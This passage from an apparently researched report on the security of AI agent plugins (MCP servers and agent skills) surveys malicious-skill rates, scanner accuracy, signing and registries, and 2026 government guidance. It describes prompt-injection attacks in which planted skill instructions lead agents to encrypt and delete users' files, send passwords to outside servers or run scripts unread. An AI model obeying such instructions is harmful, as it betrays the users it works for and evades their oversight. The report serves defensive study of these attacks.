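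The true number could be higher, because each test ran for at most a minute. The researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 missed attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test, and the paper does not establish how many of those were malicious. If all were, the malicious share would rise from 0.16% to about 4%.

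But 157 may also be too high. Yang and colleagues re-examined these skills, asking separately whether the author intended harm and whether the skill could cause it. They confirmed 95 as malicious and judged 34 benign. The other 28 were either legitimate but risky or of unclear intent. The registries removed all 157, but this is weak evidence that all were malicious, since a registry may remove a reported skill just to be safe.

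Holzbauer and colleagues started with the skills that scanners had flagged, which made up 46.8% of those on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The scanners often disagreed. Five scanners had all checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh, and at least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

The researchers suspected that many warnings were false because scanners check each skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that handles cloud passwords may look alarming alone but make sense in a repository for managing cloud servers. From a collection of 238,180 skills, they sampled those that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 check had flagged. They then used a language model to compare each skill with its repository's code and documentation. Of 2,887 cases, 15 remained suspicious.

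That is 0.52% of the flagged cases, not of all skills, although the paper's abstract can be read as meaning all skills. The sample also left out ClawHub, the site of the best-documented attacks, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare them with. An attacker who controls the whole repository can also write documentation to match a malicious skill. Still, the conclusion that most warnings are false is probably right. Of 20 randomly sampled repositories, 18 could still be opened, and two reviewers judged all 18 to be benign.

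| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Malicious, careless or risky content | 26.1% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases | Still suspicious beside the repository | 15 (0.52%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Flagged, then confirmed by two people | 131 (0.10%) |
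| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Flagged, then confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |

The three studies that confirmed malicious skills found roughly similar rates, between 0.1% and 0.3%. All three could miss attacks that their first automated search did not pick up. People also disagree about what counts as malicious. Etteib and colleagues had two security-trained reviewers examine 359 flagged skills. The reviewers judged 131 malicious, 27 harmless and 80 to be security-testing tools, but could not settle the other 121. The paper's 83% precision figure (the share of alarms that were correct) excludes the disputed cases and the testing tools.

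### How agents respond to a harmful skill

SKILL-INJECT tests what happens once a malicious skill is installed. Schmotz and colleagues added harmful instructions to 23 ordinary skills and gave agents normal tasks that used them. Some of the instructions were plainly destructive. One, added to a guide to writing Python, was to lock the user's documents with a password, send the password to an outside server and delete the originals.

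Other instructions could be legitimate. A skill for making presentations included a line telling the agent to back up every changed file to "our central server". An employer might well require that, but an attacker could use the same words to steal documents. The researchers therefore ran these cases with no policy, with a policy authorising the action, and with a policy warning against it.

For the plainly harmful instructions, some of the results were:

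| Model | Success in a single run | Success in at least one of five positions in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The two columns use different sets of attacks, so only large differences between them mean much. In Gray Swan's competition, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in at most 3% of attempts. The two tests differ in many ways, but one would expect a higher rate when the attack is placed among instructions the model is supposed to follow.

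Without a policy, agents carried out between 41% and 79% of the ambiguous instructions. Hiding the harmful step in a script raised the average success rate from 53.8% to 71.8%, in many cases because the model ran the script without reading it. A warning in the system prompt helped, but an attacker who could also add a sentence to the skill's description undid much of the benefit, raising the average success rate under a warning from 26% to 44% across the three models tested this way.

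All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more of the destructive instructions. The backup instruction is a different problem, because the skill doesn't show whether the user's employer approved the server. When Schmotz and colleagues had models screen the skills before use, the models accepted 88% to 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the altered ones, but many models also rejected backups that a policy had explicitly authorised.

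### Scanners tested on unfamiliar skills

Yang and colleagues compared six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven collections. Marketplaces were using four of the scanners. ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged none of the benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The best marketplace scanner was Cisco's skill-scanner paired with Qwen3.6, an open model. It caught 95.1% of the malicious skills but also flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. The best scanner overall was skill-vetter, an agent skill that no marketplace uses. With the same model, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones.

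Many false alarms came from actions that are suspicious only in other contexts. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal way to identify a customer. Missed attacks were often errors of judgement too. In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across three models, it detected the malicious content but then dismissed it. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these mistakes, which improved its balance between attacks caught and false alarms in eight of nine tests.

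A scanner can also detect new types of attack well but wrongly flag many benign skills from new sources. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score SKILL.md files. The model caught 95.6% of attacks and flagged 3.3% of benign skills when tested on attack types absent from its training data. It caught 97.3% of attacks but flagged 36.0% of benign skills when the skills came from sources it had never seen.

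One of those unfamiliar sources generated 90 pairs of skills that differed only in a command. The harmless version checked free disk space, and the harmful one deleted files. SkillScreen flagged both versions in every pair. GPT-5.5, given the same text, flagged none of the harmless versions. But across all the unfamiliar sources, GPT-5.5 at its ordinary setting caught only 42.8% of malicious skills.

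Both studies used fixed collections, so they do not measure how well the scanners would work against attackers who reword a skill until it passes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious. That is 0.2%, in line with the surveys. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce:

- true alarms: 200 × 0.95 = 190
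- false alarms: 99,800 × 0.05 = 4,990

Only 190 of the 5,180 alarms are correct, or about one in 27. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, reviewers needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that rate, checking every alarm would take one person 1,300 to 2,600 hours and would still miss the ten malicious skills that raised no alarm.

The same calculation with the measured error rates gives:

| Scanner | Caught | Benign skills flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
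|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% | 15 | 0 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 186 | 6,287 |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 190 | 17,764 |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar attacks | 95.6% | 3.3% | 191 | 3,293 |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar sources | 97.3% | 36.0% | 195 | 35,928 |

These figures are illustrative, since the benign skills in the tests may not resemble those in a marketplace. The zero for ClawHub's rules is also uncertain, because a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% could still produce no false alarms among 591 skills. That rate would mean about 500 false alarms here.

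In the example, a scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.19% of benign ones for half its alarms to be correct. None of the scanners that caught most attacks came close to that rate. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. If 20% of the skills were malicious, as on ClawHub during ClawHavoc, the scanner in the example would give 19,000 true alarms and 4,000 false ones. A scanner that is useful when many uploads are malicious may overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when few are.

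### Signing, pinning and registries

A review or scan can at best show that a skill looked harmless at the time. Other measures can show where a skill came from and whether it has changed.

An author signs a skill by using a secret key to produce a code that matches the skill's exact files, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check that code. If hosts required signatures, a stranger who took over an abandoned GitHub name could not pass off new files as the previous owner's. But a signature does not show that the files are safe, and the ClawHavoc attackers could have signed every upload. Li and colleagues found no marketplace that requires publishers to prove who they are, so a signature might not identify a real person.

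Version pinning extends the fingerprint check proposed for MCP tool descriptions to every file in a skill's folder. This would stop an author from silently replacing an approved skill, as the developer of postmark-mcp did with an MCP server. It would also make users wait longer for legitimate security fixes.

Pinning covers only the files in the folder. A skill can tell the agent to follow instructions from a web page, and the page can change while the skill stays the same. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 skills in which 17,822 referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. A script may also download the newest version of other software each time it runs, so the pin has to include that software too. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* reports that most skills on ClawHub lack the usual files for listing such dependencies, which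 makes it harder to notice when the pin leaves one out.

A registry that stores the files itself, as ClawHub does, protects users from hijacked GitHub addresses and can withdraw a bad skill from sale or download. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that other marketplaces do the same. But the skills standard has no way to extend a withdrawal to copies already installed, as the July campaign showed. A host could check installed skills against a list of withdrawn fingerprints. This would catch exact copies from any source, but changing one character in a skill would be enough to evade the check.

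None of these measures deals with harm from a combination of skills. If one skill fetches web pages and another sends mail, together they make the familiar mail attack possible, even if both authors are honest and every signature is valid. A dishonest author can also split an attack across two skills, with a harmless-looking one telling the agent to install the other. Etteib and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could miss a split attack because it checks each skill separately.

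*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangerous combinations of skills by working out what each skill reads and does, then checking for risky links between them. Among 2,500 skills from ClawHub, the high-risk ones formed a single connected network. More than 90% of the most popular skills failed the audit. These results describe possible attack paths, not attacks that happened. Because so many popular skills failed, the audit gives users little help in choosing between them.

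A marketplace is also poorly suited to this check. A marketplace with 100,000 skills has about five billion possible pairs, and its operator does not know which ones a user will install. The host only has to check the skills a user has installed, and 20 skills form just 190 pairs.

The host can also limit what each skill may do. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default and giving each one only the access it needs. If hosts enforced such limits, a PDF skill with access to one folder and no network connection could not upload the user's keys, whatever instructions it contained. A backup skill needs to read files and send them somewhere, so the host would also have to check that the user had approved the server.

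## 2026: official guidance and the dispute over standards

No rule yet requires a host to limit what a skill can access, or a marketplace to identify its publishers. In 2026, several government agencies and industry groups published documents that could lead to such rules. The documents differ considerably in how much a developer would have to do to follow them.

### Four kinds of document

Access tokens illustrate the difference. A list of risks includes the possibility that someone may steal a token and use it elsewhere. A list of recommended controls includes using short-lived tokens with narrow scopes. A protocol specification defines what the software must do, for example that an MCP server must reject a token meant for another server. A testable standard adds a test procedure and the result required to pass. In this case, the tester sends the server a token meant for another server,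 and the server passes only if it rejects the token. Two testers examining the same product should then reach the same verdict.

MCP's own revisions are protocol specifications. Some of their provisions, such as the token check, would be easy to turn into tests, but others, such as the consent principles, are not binding.

OWASP, whose 2023 list had an entry on plugin design, now has separate top-ten lists for agents and for MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a paper on threats to MCP. In April Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers agents in general. In May the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance specific to MCP, titled *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

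The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published two posts in a blog series on how to identify agents and control their access. *Back to the Future* appeared in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, came out on 9 November.

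| Document | Kind |
|---|---|
| OWASP lists for agents and for MCP | Risks, with advice on each |
| Coalition for Secure AI's MCP paper | Mainly risks |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (April) | Recommended controls |
| NSA's MCP document (May) | Risks and recommended controls |
| NIST's first identity post (August) | Recommended controls, with pointers to existing specifications |
| NIST's second identity post (October) | Design principles |
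| NIST's draft taxonomy (November) | Names and definitions for attacks and mitigations |

None of them is a testable standard. The taxonomy may help someone write one, because testers must agree on what counts as an attack before they can agree on whether a product resists it. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents, with a new index that lets other documents refer to a particular attack. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December.

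### Why American documents now write "SI"

Since October 2026, US government documents have generally used "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". A White House executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), prompted the change. Some federal agencies still use "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

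Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The agencies use the new term for the same systems as before. In January NIST defined an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives it tools. The October definition of an SI agent system, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is almost identical except for the name. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

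NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, legal definitions remain unchanged for now, so anyone looking for the rules on agents has to search for both the old and new terms.

### What the NSA found

The NSA wrote its MCP document mainly for US defence and national-security systems and the companies that supply them. Its central finding is that "MCP's rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, whose designers also left much unspecified. This gave developers freedom but no clear guide to safe use.

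The NSA based its judgement on the MCP specification as it stood in November 2025 and on published research. It did not measure how fast MCP or its security developed. Its examples of real-world problems include Invariant Labs' attacks through GitHub and WhatsApp and the flaw in MCP Inspector. Most are researchers' demonstrations, which show what an attacker could do but not how often such attacks happen.

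Several of the gaps it names concern access. MCP did not define how to tie a session to a person's identity, and clients, servers and hosts could all handle data without access control. Many implementations have no login, and those with one often do not distinguish permission to read a record from permission to create, change or delete one. Clients and servers also have no standard way to exchange role-based permissions (rights that go with a job, such as clerk or manager) when they connect.

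Other gaps appear after a user has given approval. A trusted server can often gain new abilities or reach new data without anyone approving the change, which makes a rug pull possible. The specification largely leaves developers to decide how to renew, expire and revoke tokens. It also does not ensure that repeating a message is harmless, so if a request to pay an invoice arrives twice, the developer's code determines whether the server pays twice.

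The NSA reports that many implementations keep minimal logs or none, and that servers often fail to separate one task's data from another's. For example, a developer might set up a server for weather reports without restrictions, and someone might later reuse it for sensitive data about the same location. Attackers can also exhaust a server by flooding it with prompts or by starting tasks that keep generating more tasks.

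LLM assistants may differ in how they use their history to interpret a request, a gap with little precedent in ordinary software. For example, one assistant may connect a travel request to an earlier email about a holiday, while another treats the same request as new. An attacker who can add material to an assistant's history may be able to steer what it does later.

Parts of the analysis are debatable or are now out of date. The NSA writes that MCP reverses the familiar pattern in which clients request data from servers. That fairly describes sampling, in which a server sends the host a request to run the model, but ordinary tool calls go from client to server. Two months after the NSA's release, MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling and removed sessions, so the complaint about sessions no longer applies to the current version, although authorization is still optional.

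### Which recommendations a tester could check

The NSA makes nine recommendations but supplies no tests for them. An assessor could devise tests, as in the middle column below, but would then need details that the NSA does not specify.

| Recommendation | A possible test | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Use maintained MCP projects, and run them locally where possible | Look up the date of the last release | How recent it must be |
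| Separate tools and data into trust zones | Try to send data to an address the outgoing proxy should block | Which tools belong in which zone |
| Validate every tool's inputs | Send malformed, oversized or out-of-range values | Which valid-looking values are wrong for the context |
| Sandbox tools | Run a tool that tries to open a forbidden file | What each tool needs |
| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | Alter a message, or send it again later | A signature format that all MCP software understands |
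| Filter the output of tools | Feed in known injections | How many the filter must catch |
| Log every call, with its inputs and the identities involved | Make a call and look for it in the log | A common format |
| Track and patch vulnerabilities | Ask for the inventory of servers and versions | How soon to patch |
| Scan the network for open servers | Set up a server without a login and see whether the scan finds it | How often to scan |

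The advice on sandboxing and logging comes closest to being testable as written, while the advice on filtering is the furthest from it. The NSA suggests scanning for forbidden keywords and detecting injections, but a filter that passed a test would offer little proof that it could stop attackers who adapt. The agency also warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still maturing.

Most of the nine would not stop the attack in the mail example. The call that forwards the user's email has valid inputs, and a host that signs messages would sign the call correctly. An outgoing proxy would let it through as ordinary traffic to the approved mail service. A filter might catch the planted request, and a log would help reconstruct the theft afterwards.

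Trust zones would prevent it if the organisation separated tools that read public web pages from tools that reach private mail. The NSA similarly recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. But like earlier proposals for isolation, this separation would also stop an assistant from mailing a colleague a summary of a web page.

### NIST asks, and industry answers

On 8 January, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and accepted comments until 9 March. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, so it excluded ordinary chatbots.

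Many of NIST's questions were basic. It asked which threats are unique to agents, how mature the available controls are in research and in practice, and how to assess the security of a particular agent. It also asked what keeps organisations from following existing guidelines and how much progress developers had made on ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions.

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. In NIST's summary (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents present new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote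 standards.

The replies also agreed on some technical points. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents generally regarded indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and defences inside the model as insufficient. The search company Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, were among those who wanted at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model, which is the principle behind CaMeL and FIDES. Industry opinion has changed considerably since OpenAI dismissed the findings of Iqbal and colleagues in 2023.

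Respondents often recommended what they sell. Okta, an identity company, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and Splunk, which sells monitoring software, stressed monitoring. Both may still be right, but the replies are better evidence of what the industry would accept than of what works.

### The case for setting standards early

Supporters of early standards argue that without them, developers will keep choosing convenience. NIST's identity specialists write that early deployments of agents are "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security". They call this understandable, since companies are under pressure to show returns, but warn that it brings back practices that security teams have spent decades trying to eliminate. For example, people give agents their own passwords, and developers give agents keys that never expire.

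The NSA objects that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Thousands of developers must each secure their own implementation, which is how the account-linking flaws of 2023 arose. The agency calls for clearer specifications and for implementers, researchers and standards organisations to work together, though its own advice is voluntary.

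The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made a commercial argument to NIST that "the public and enterprises will more confidently and readily adopt" agents if developers address the deeper security problems. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, described a mismatch between what people expect from agents' access controls and what developers have built. It said the underlying infrastructure "is still maturing in its use and deployment".

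### The case against prescriptive rules

Trade associations, including BSA, which represents software companies, and the telecommunications association USTelecom, replied that NIST should issue guidance and let companies decide how to apply it. Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise their request as "voluntary, risk-based, non-prescriptive guidance". The Consumer Technology Association cited a forecast of $450 to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030, but the forecast does not show how much of that revenue any particular rule would cost.

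The most common position in the replies was, in Wallsten and Oh Lam's words, "Don't build a new regime — extend the existing one". Amazon and Microsoft were among those who wanted NIST to add sections on agents to documents that companies already follow, such as its catalogue of security controls. Amazon called limits that let agents work, instead of adding bureaucracy, a "security box". ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock out small ones.

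MCP's history partly supports the worry about acting too soon. The maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration 16 months after recommending it. A regulator who had made the recommendation compulsory would have forced companies to build something the protocol's designers no longer wanted. But the requirement that tokens name their intended server has lasted. It came from an existing OAuth standard and states a result that a tester can check.

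Wallsten and Oh Lam write that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect." Courts may treat a published NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, federal buyers may put it in contracts, and insurers may require it. If NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, every competitor would have to build around that design. They do not think any company now has enough market power to dictate the result, but they want NIST to consider the effect on competition before it chooses.

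The trade associations' argument also supports early standards, because it means NIST could change what companies do without waiting for a law. The risk depends on what the standard covers. Logging tool calls, or warning users when a tool's description has changed, takes ordinary code that developers know how to write. Requiring general assistants to track data as CaMeL or FIDES does would be premature, since those designs still prevent agents from finishing many tasks. The associations' objection is therefore much stronger against requiring data tracking than against requiring logs or warnings.

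Extending existing documents would also require new work. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Respondents generally considered NIST's digital identity guidelines a sound but incomplete foundation for agents.

### Shared tests

Google asked NIST for benchmarks designed for agents. Researchers at Princeton proposed common ways to measure reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. An agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%.

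Researchers can already test agents with AgentDojo and Gray Swan's competitions. NIST's centre has also studied agent hijacking, and said in January that the replies might inform its evaluation methods. Testing is therefore fairly advanced, but no official body has decided which test a plugin host should take or what score it needs. A standard would also have to specify how testers update their attacks.

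### Machine-readable permissions

According to NIST, concern about broad OAuth scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets software request more detailed permissions. A client could in principle request permission to send one message to one address. The Transaction Tokens specification is an attempt to carry these limits along when one agent passes work to another, so that each step can only narrow them. AuthZEN gives software a standard way to check with an outside service whether a particular action is allowed.

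The new specifications define formats for stating and checking permissions. MCP still relies on scopes, and the skills format's list of permitted tools works in only some products. None of the specifications explains how to turn a casually worded request into the right permission.

### Proof of a plugin's origin

The NSA advises caution about letting agents discover new tools while they run, unless the host can verify where a tool came from. NIST has received several proposals for doing this. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a directory that ties each agent's name to a domain. The OpenID Foundation favoured signed metadata, and the network company Cloudflare wanted cryptographic proof of permissions and origin.

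Individual companies are promoting these designs, but no official document selects one. MCP's maintainers opened a preview of a central server registry in September 2025, and the NSA suggests that organisations use the registry software to list their approved servers.

### Agent identity

More official work has gone into identity than into anything else on the list. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a practical project. The centre was still asking how AI agents differ from other software agents and what information is essential for identifying one. The two blog posts draw on this project, and NIST plans an online resource hub and further publications. In March, the Coalition for Secure AI released version 1.0 of its own principles in *Agentic Identity and Access Management*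 (2026).

Companies that run their own agents can start identifying them now. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, and says companies can do this with OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software. Records would then distinguish an agent acting for Alice from Alice herself. Consumer products are harder, because a shop or bank may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials for agents, but NIST says that work is in its early phases. The US government has no unified identity system for agents across its agencies, as the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

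*Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that NIST's project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. This limit matters for plugins and means that the project starts with the easier case, in which one organisation controls the agents.

A reliable identity would not have stopped the message in the mail example, because the user's own assistant sent it. In another part of the project, NIST wants to track where prompts and data came from, so that software can use this information when deciding whether to allow an action. The mail service, or a checkpoint in front of it, would then have some sign that a web page, not the user, had prompted the call. FIDES already does this with labels inside one system, but there is no standard for passing them between companies.

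### Logs

MCP's specification gives only basic guidance on logging. The NSA wants organisations to record every call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NIST that standards for this kind of logging are underdeveloped. Splunk, whose business would benefit from such standards, agreed.

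To find out why a model forwarded a message, an investigator would need the text it had read beforehand, which the NSA's list does not include. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of a web page is unaltered, but it cannot reveal what the page contained. Because the text a model reads may include private mail, a logging standard would have to settle how long a host keeps it and who may read it, as well as the log format.

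### Incident reporting

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

The practices centre on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. A footnote excludes prompt injection as a primary cause, because the resulting actions were instructed by an adversary. The theft in the mail example would therefore fall outside the definition. It could still qualify as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which federal law defines broadly enough to include unlawful threats to the confidentiality of information. But the mail service would have seen nothing unusual and might never learn that it had an incident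 to report.

NIST is also working on AI incident management more broadly. More than 400 people attended its workshop on the subject in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from malfunction and misuse. NIST's plans include updating its main guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network separately asked for a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities modelled on the one for ordinary software. Such a catalogue would need a way to record attacks that involve no bug in any one product.

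### Combinations of plugins

Official bodies have done the least work on how to judge plugins in combination. The NSA writes that small inconsistencies between components can compound into something an attacker can exploit. It recommends treating the whole environment as a continuum, but apart from trust zones it offers no method for deciding whether two particular servers are safe to connect. In its January request, NIST asked about threats to multi-agent systems and about agents that interact with one another, but not about how to assess a single agent with many plugins.

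Researchers have begun work on plugin combinations with Meta's Rule of Two and SkillProbe's search for risky links between skills. Both depend on accurate information about what each plugin reads, changes and sends. A developer can describe this behavior inaccurately or change it later, so a standard for combinations would need machine-readable permissions that the host enforces, and proof that each plugin hasn't changed since it was assessed.

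## March 2023 to December 2026: the pace of plugins compared with the pace of security

In May 2026 the NSA concluded that MCP had spread faster than its security had developed, but did not measure either rate. Published dates and counts allow a rough comparison of the two, for MCP and for other kinds of plugin.

### Four dates for each kind of plugin

| Event (time since launch) | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Agent skills |
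|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2023 | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| First public exploit | May 2023 (2 months) | April 2025 (5 months) | December 2025 (2 months) |
| First authorization or vetting rule | Spring 2023 (under 3 months) | March 2025 (4 months) | By March 2026 (up to 5 months) |
| First official guidance | None found specific to plugins | May 2026 (18 months) | None found specific to skills |

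An exploit here means a public demonstration against a working product. The three exploits are the instructions hidden in a YouTube transcript, Invariant Labs' poisoned tool description, and Cato CTRL's ransomware skill. The rules are OpenAI's requirements and store review, MCP's OAuth framework, and marketplaces' scanning of skills. Guidance counts as official only if it comes from a government body, so OWASP's 2023 list is excluded.

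The first rules were not especially late. MCP's maintainers published their OAuth framework on 26 March 2025, shortly before Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning, an attack that login rules cannot stop. Government guidance took much longer, and the maintainers had revised the protocol three times before the NSA published its document.

Three cases are too few to establish a trend. The exploit dates depend partly on how many researchers were looking for exploits, and earlier demonstrations may exist. The rule dates are when someone published each rule, not when developers began to follow it.

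OpenAI knew of the danger before it released plugins to the public, because its testers had already found prompt injection. It lacked a reliable defence. By December 2026, no design had passed all four tests for an established pattern, 44 months after the launch of ChatGPT plugins, 24 months after the launch of MCP and about 14 months after the launch of skills.

### What the growth figures count

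In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the official toolkits for building clients and servers. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number at more than 400 million, a fourfold increase during the year.

A download means only that a computer fetched a copy of the toolkit. Automated tests may fetch a new copy whenever a programmer changes the code, and a cloud service may do so whenever it starts another machine. One company can therefore generate thousands of downloads without adding a server or a user, while a single copy can run a server that a million people use.

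*Exposed by Design* reports that the security company Censys had counted more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026. Half a billion downloads a month would be roughly 24,000 for each endpoint. Private and local servers must account for some of the gap between downloads and public endpoints, but nobody has a reliable count of those servers.

Server counts also depend on how a server is defined. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) reported close to 2,000 entries in the official registry, up 407% in about two months. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, began with 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, of which only 7,973 responded as MCP servers should.

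| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 268 | June 2023 | Plugins in ChatGPT's store |
| Close to 2,000 | November 2025 | Entries in MCP's registry |
| 7,973 | Published May 2026 | Remote MCP servers that responded to a test |
| Over 21,000 | May 2026 | Public MCP endpoints seen by Censys |
| Over 950 | July 2026 | MCP servers in Claude's directory |
| Close to 500 million a month | July 2026 | Downloads of MCP's main SDKs |

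Even Censys's own figures can be hard to reconcile. Kale had cited a Censys count of 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April 2026. The number could have grown by two-thirds within weeks, but Censys more likely counted different things each time.

Anthropic comes closest to giving a user count. It says that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day. There is also some evidence of heavy use at individual companies. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in July that agents made nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. All these figures are consistent with rapid growth, but they do not show how many people use plugins in total.

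### Servers without a login

Of the 7,973 servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 40.6% offered their tools without requiring a login, 29.0% used a fixed key or token, and 30.5% used OAuth.

*Exposed by Design* found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 70% lacked OAuth, but many of those had another kind of login. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the higher percentage in the later one is not evidence that practice got worse.

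Zhou and colleagues also looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

They then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. This sample probably overstates the problem. It includes only servers that advertised dynamic client registration, and the researchers had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. Those servers may well have been better protected.

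### Maintenance and repair

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* used records of code changes to show that a small core of projects gets intensive work while many others get little, so security can improve when a server disappears. Nine servers that *Exposed by Design* rated critical had been repaired or taken offline by the next measurement three days later.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* measured how long developers took to fix 53 flaws in open-source servers. Developers who fixed a flaw took an average of 37.3 days after the first public report. The flaws still open when the study ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

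The paper calls this response slow. Researchers often give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, as *Exposed by Design* did, so 37 days is not unusually long by itself. But these flaws were already public, so attackers could use the same reports while developers worked on a fix.

The average fix changed about 204 lines of code, and four of the 41 fixes examined left the flaw exploitable. In one case, a developer added a filter to stop a server from fetching private network addresses. A user then pointed out that the known ways around the original project's filter still worked.

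Users may also miss changes to the servers they have installed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 40.6% of registry servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same name. For 4.2%, another host had taken over the address, and the registry had no way to tell clients. Many of these changes may be legitimate. But the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody can use its data to detect a rug pull in a tool's description.

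### Langflow: three rounds of repair

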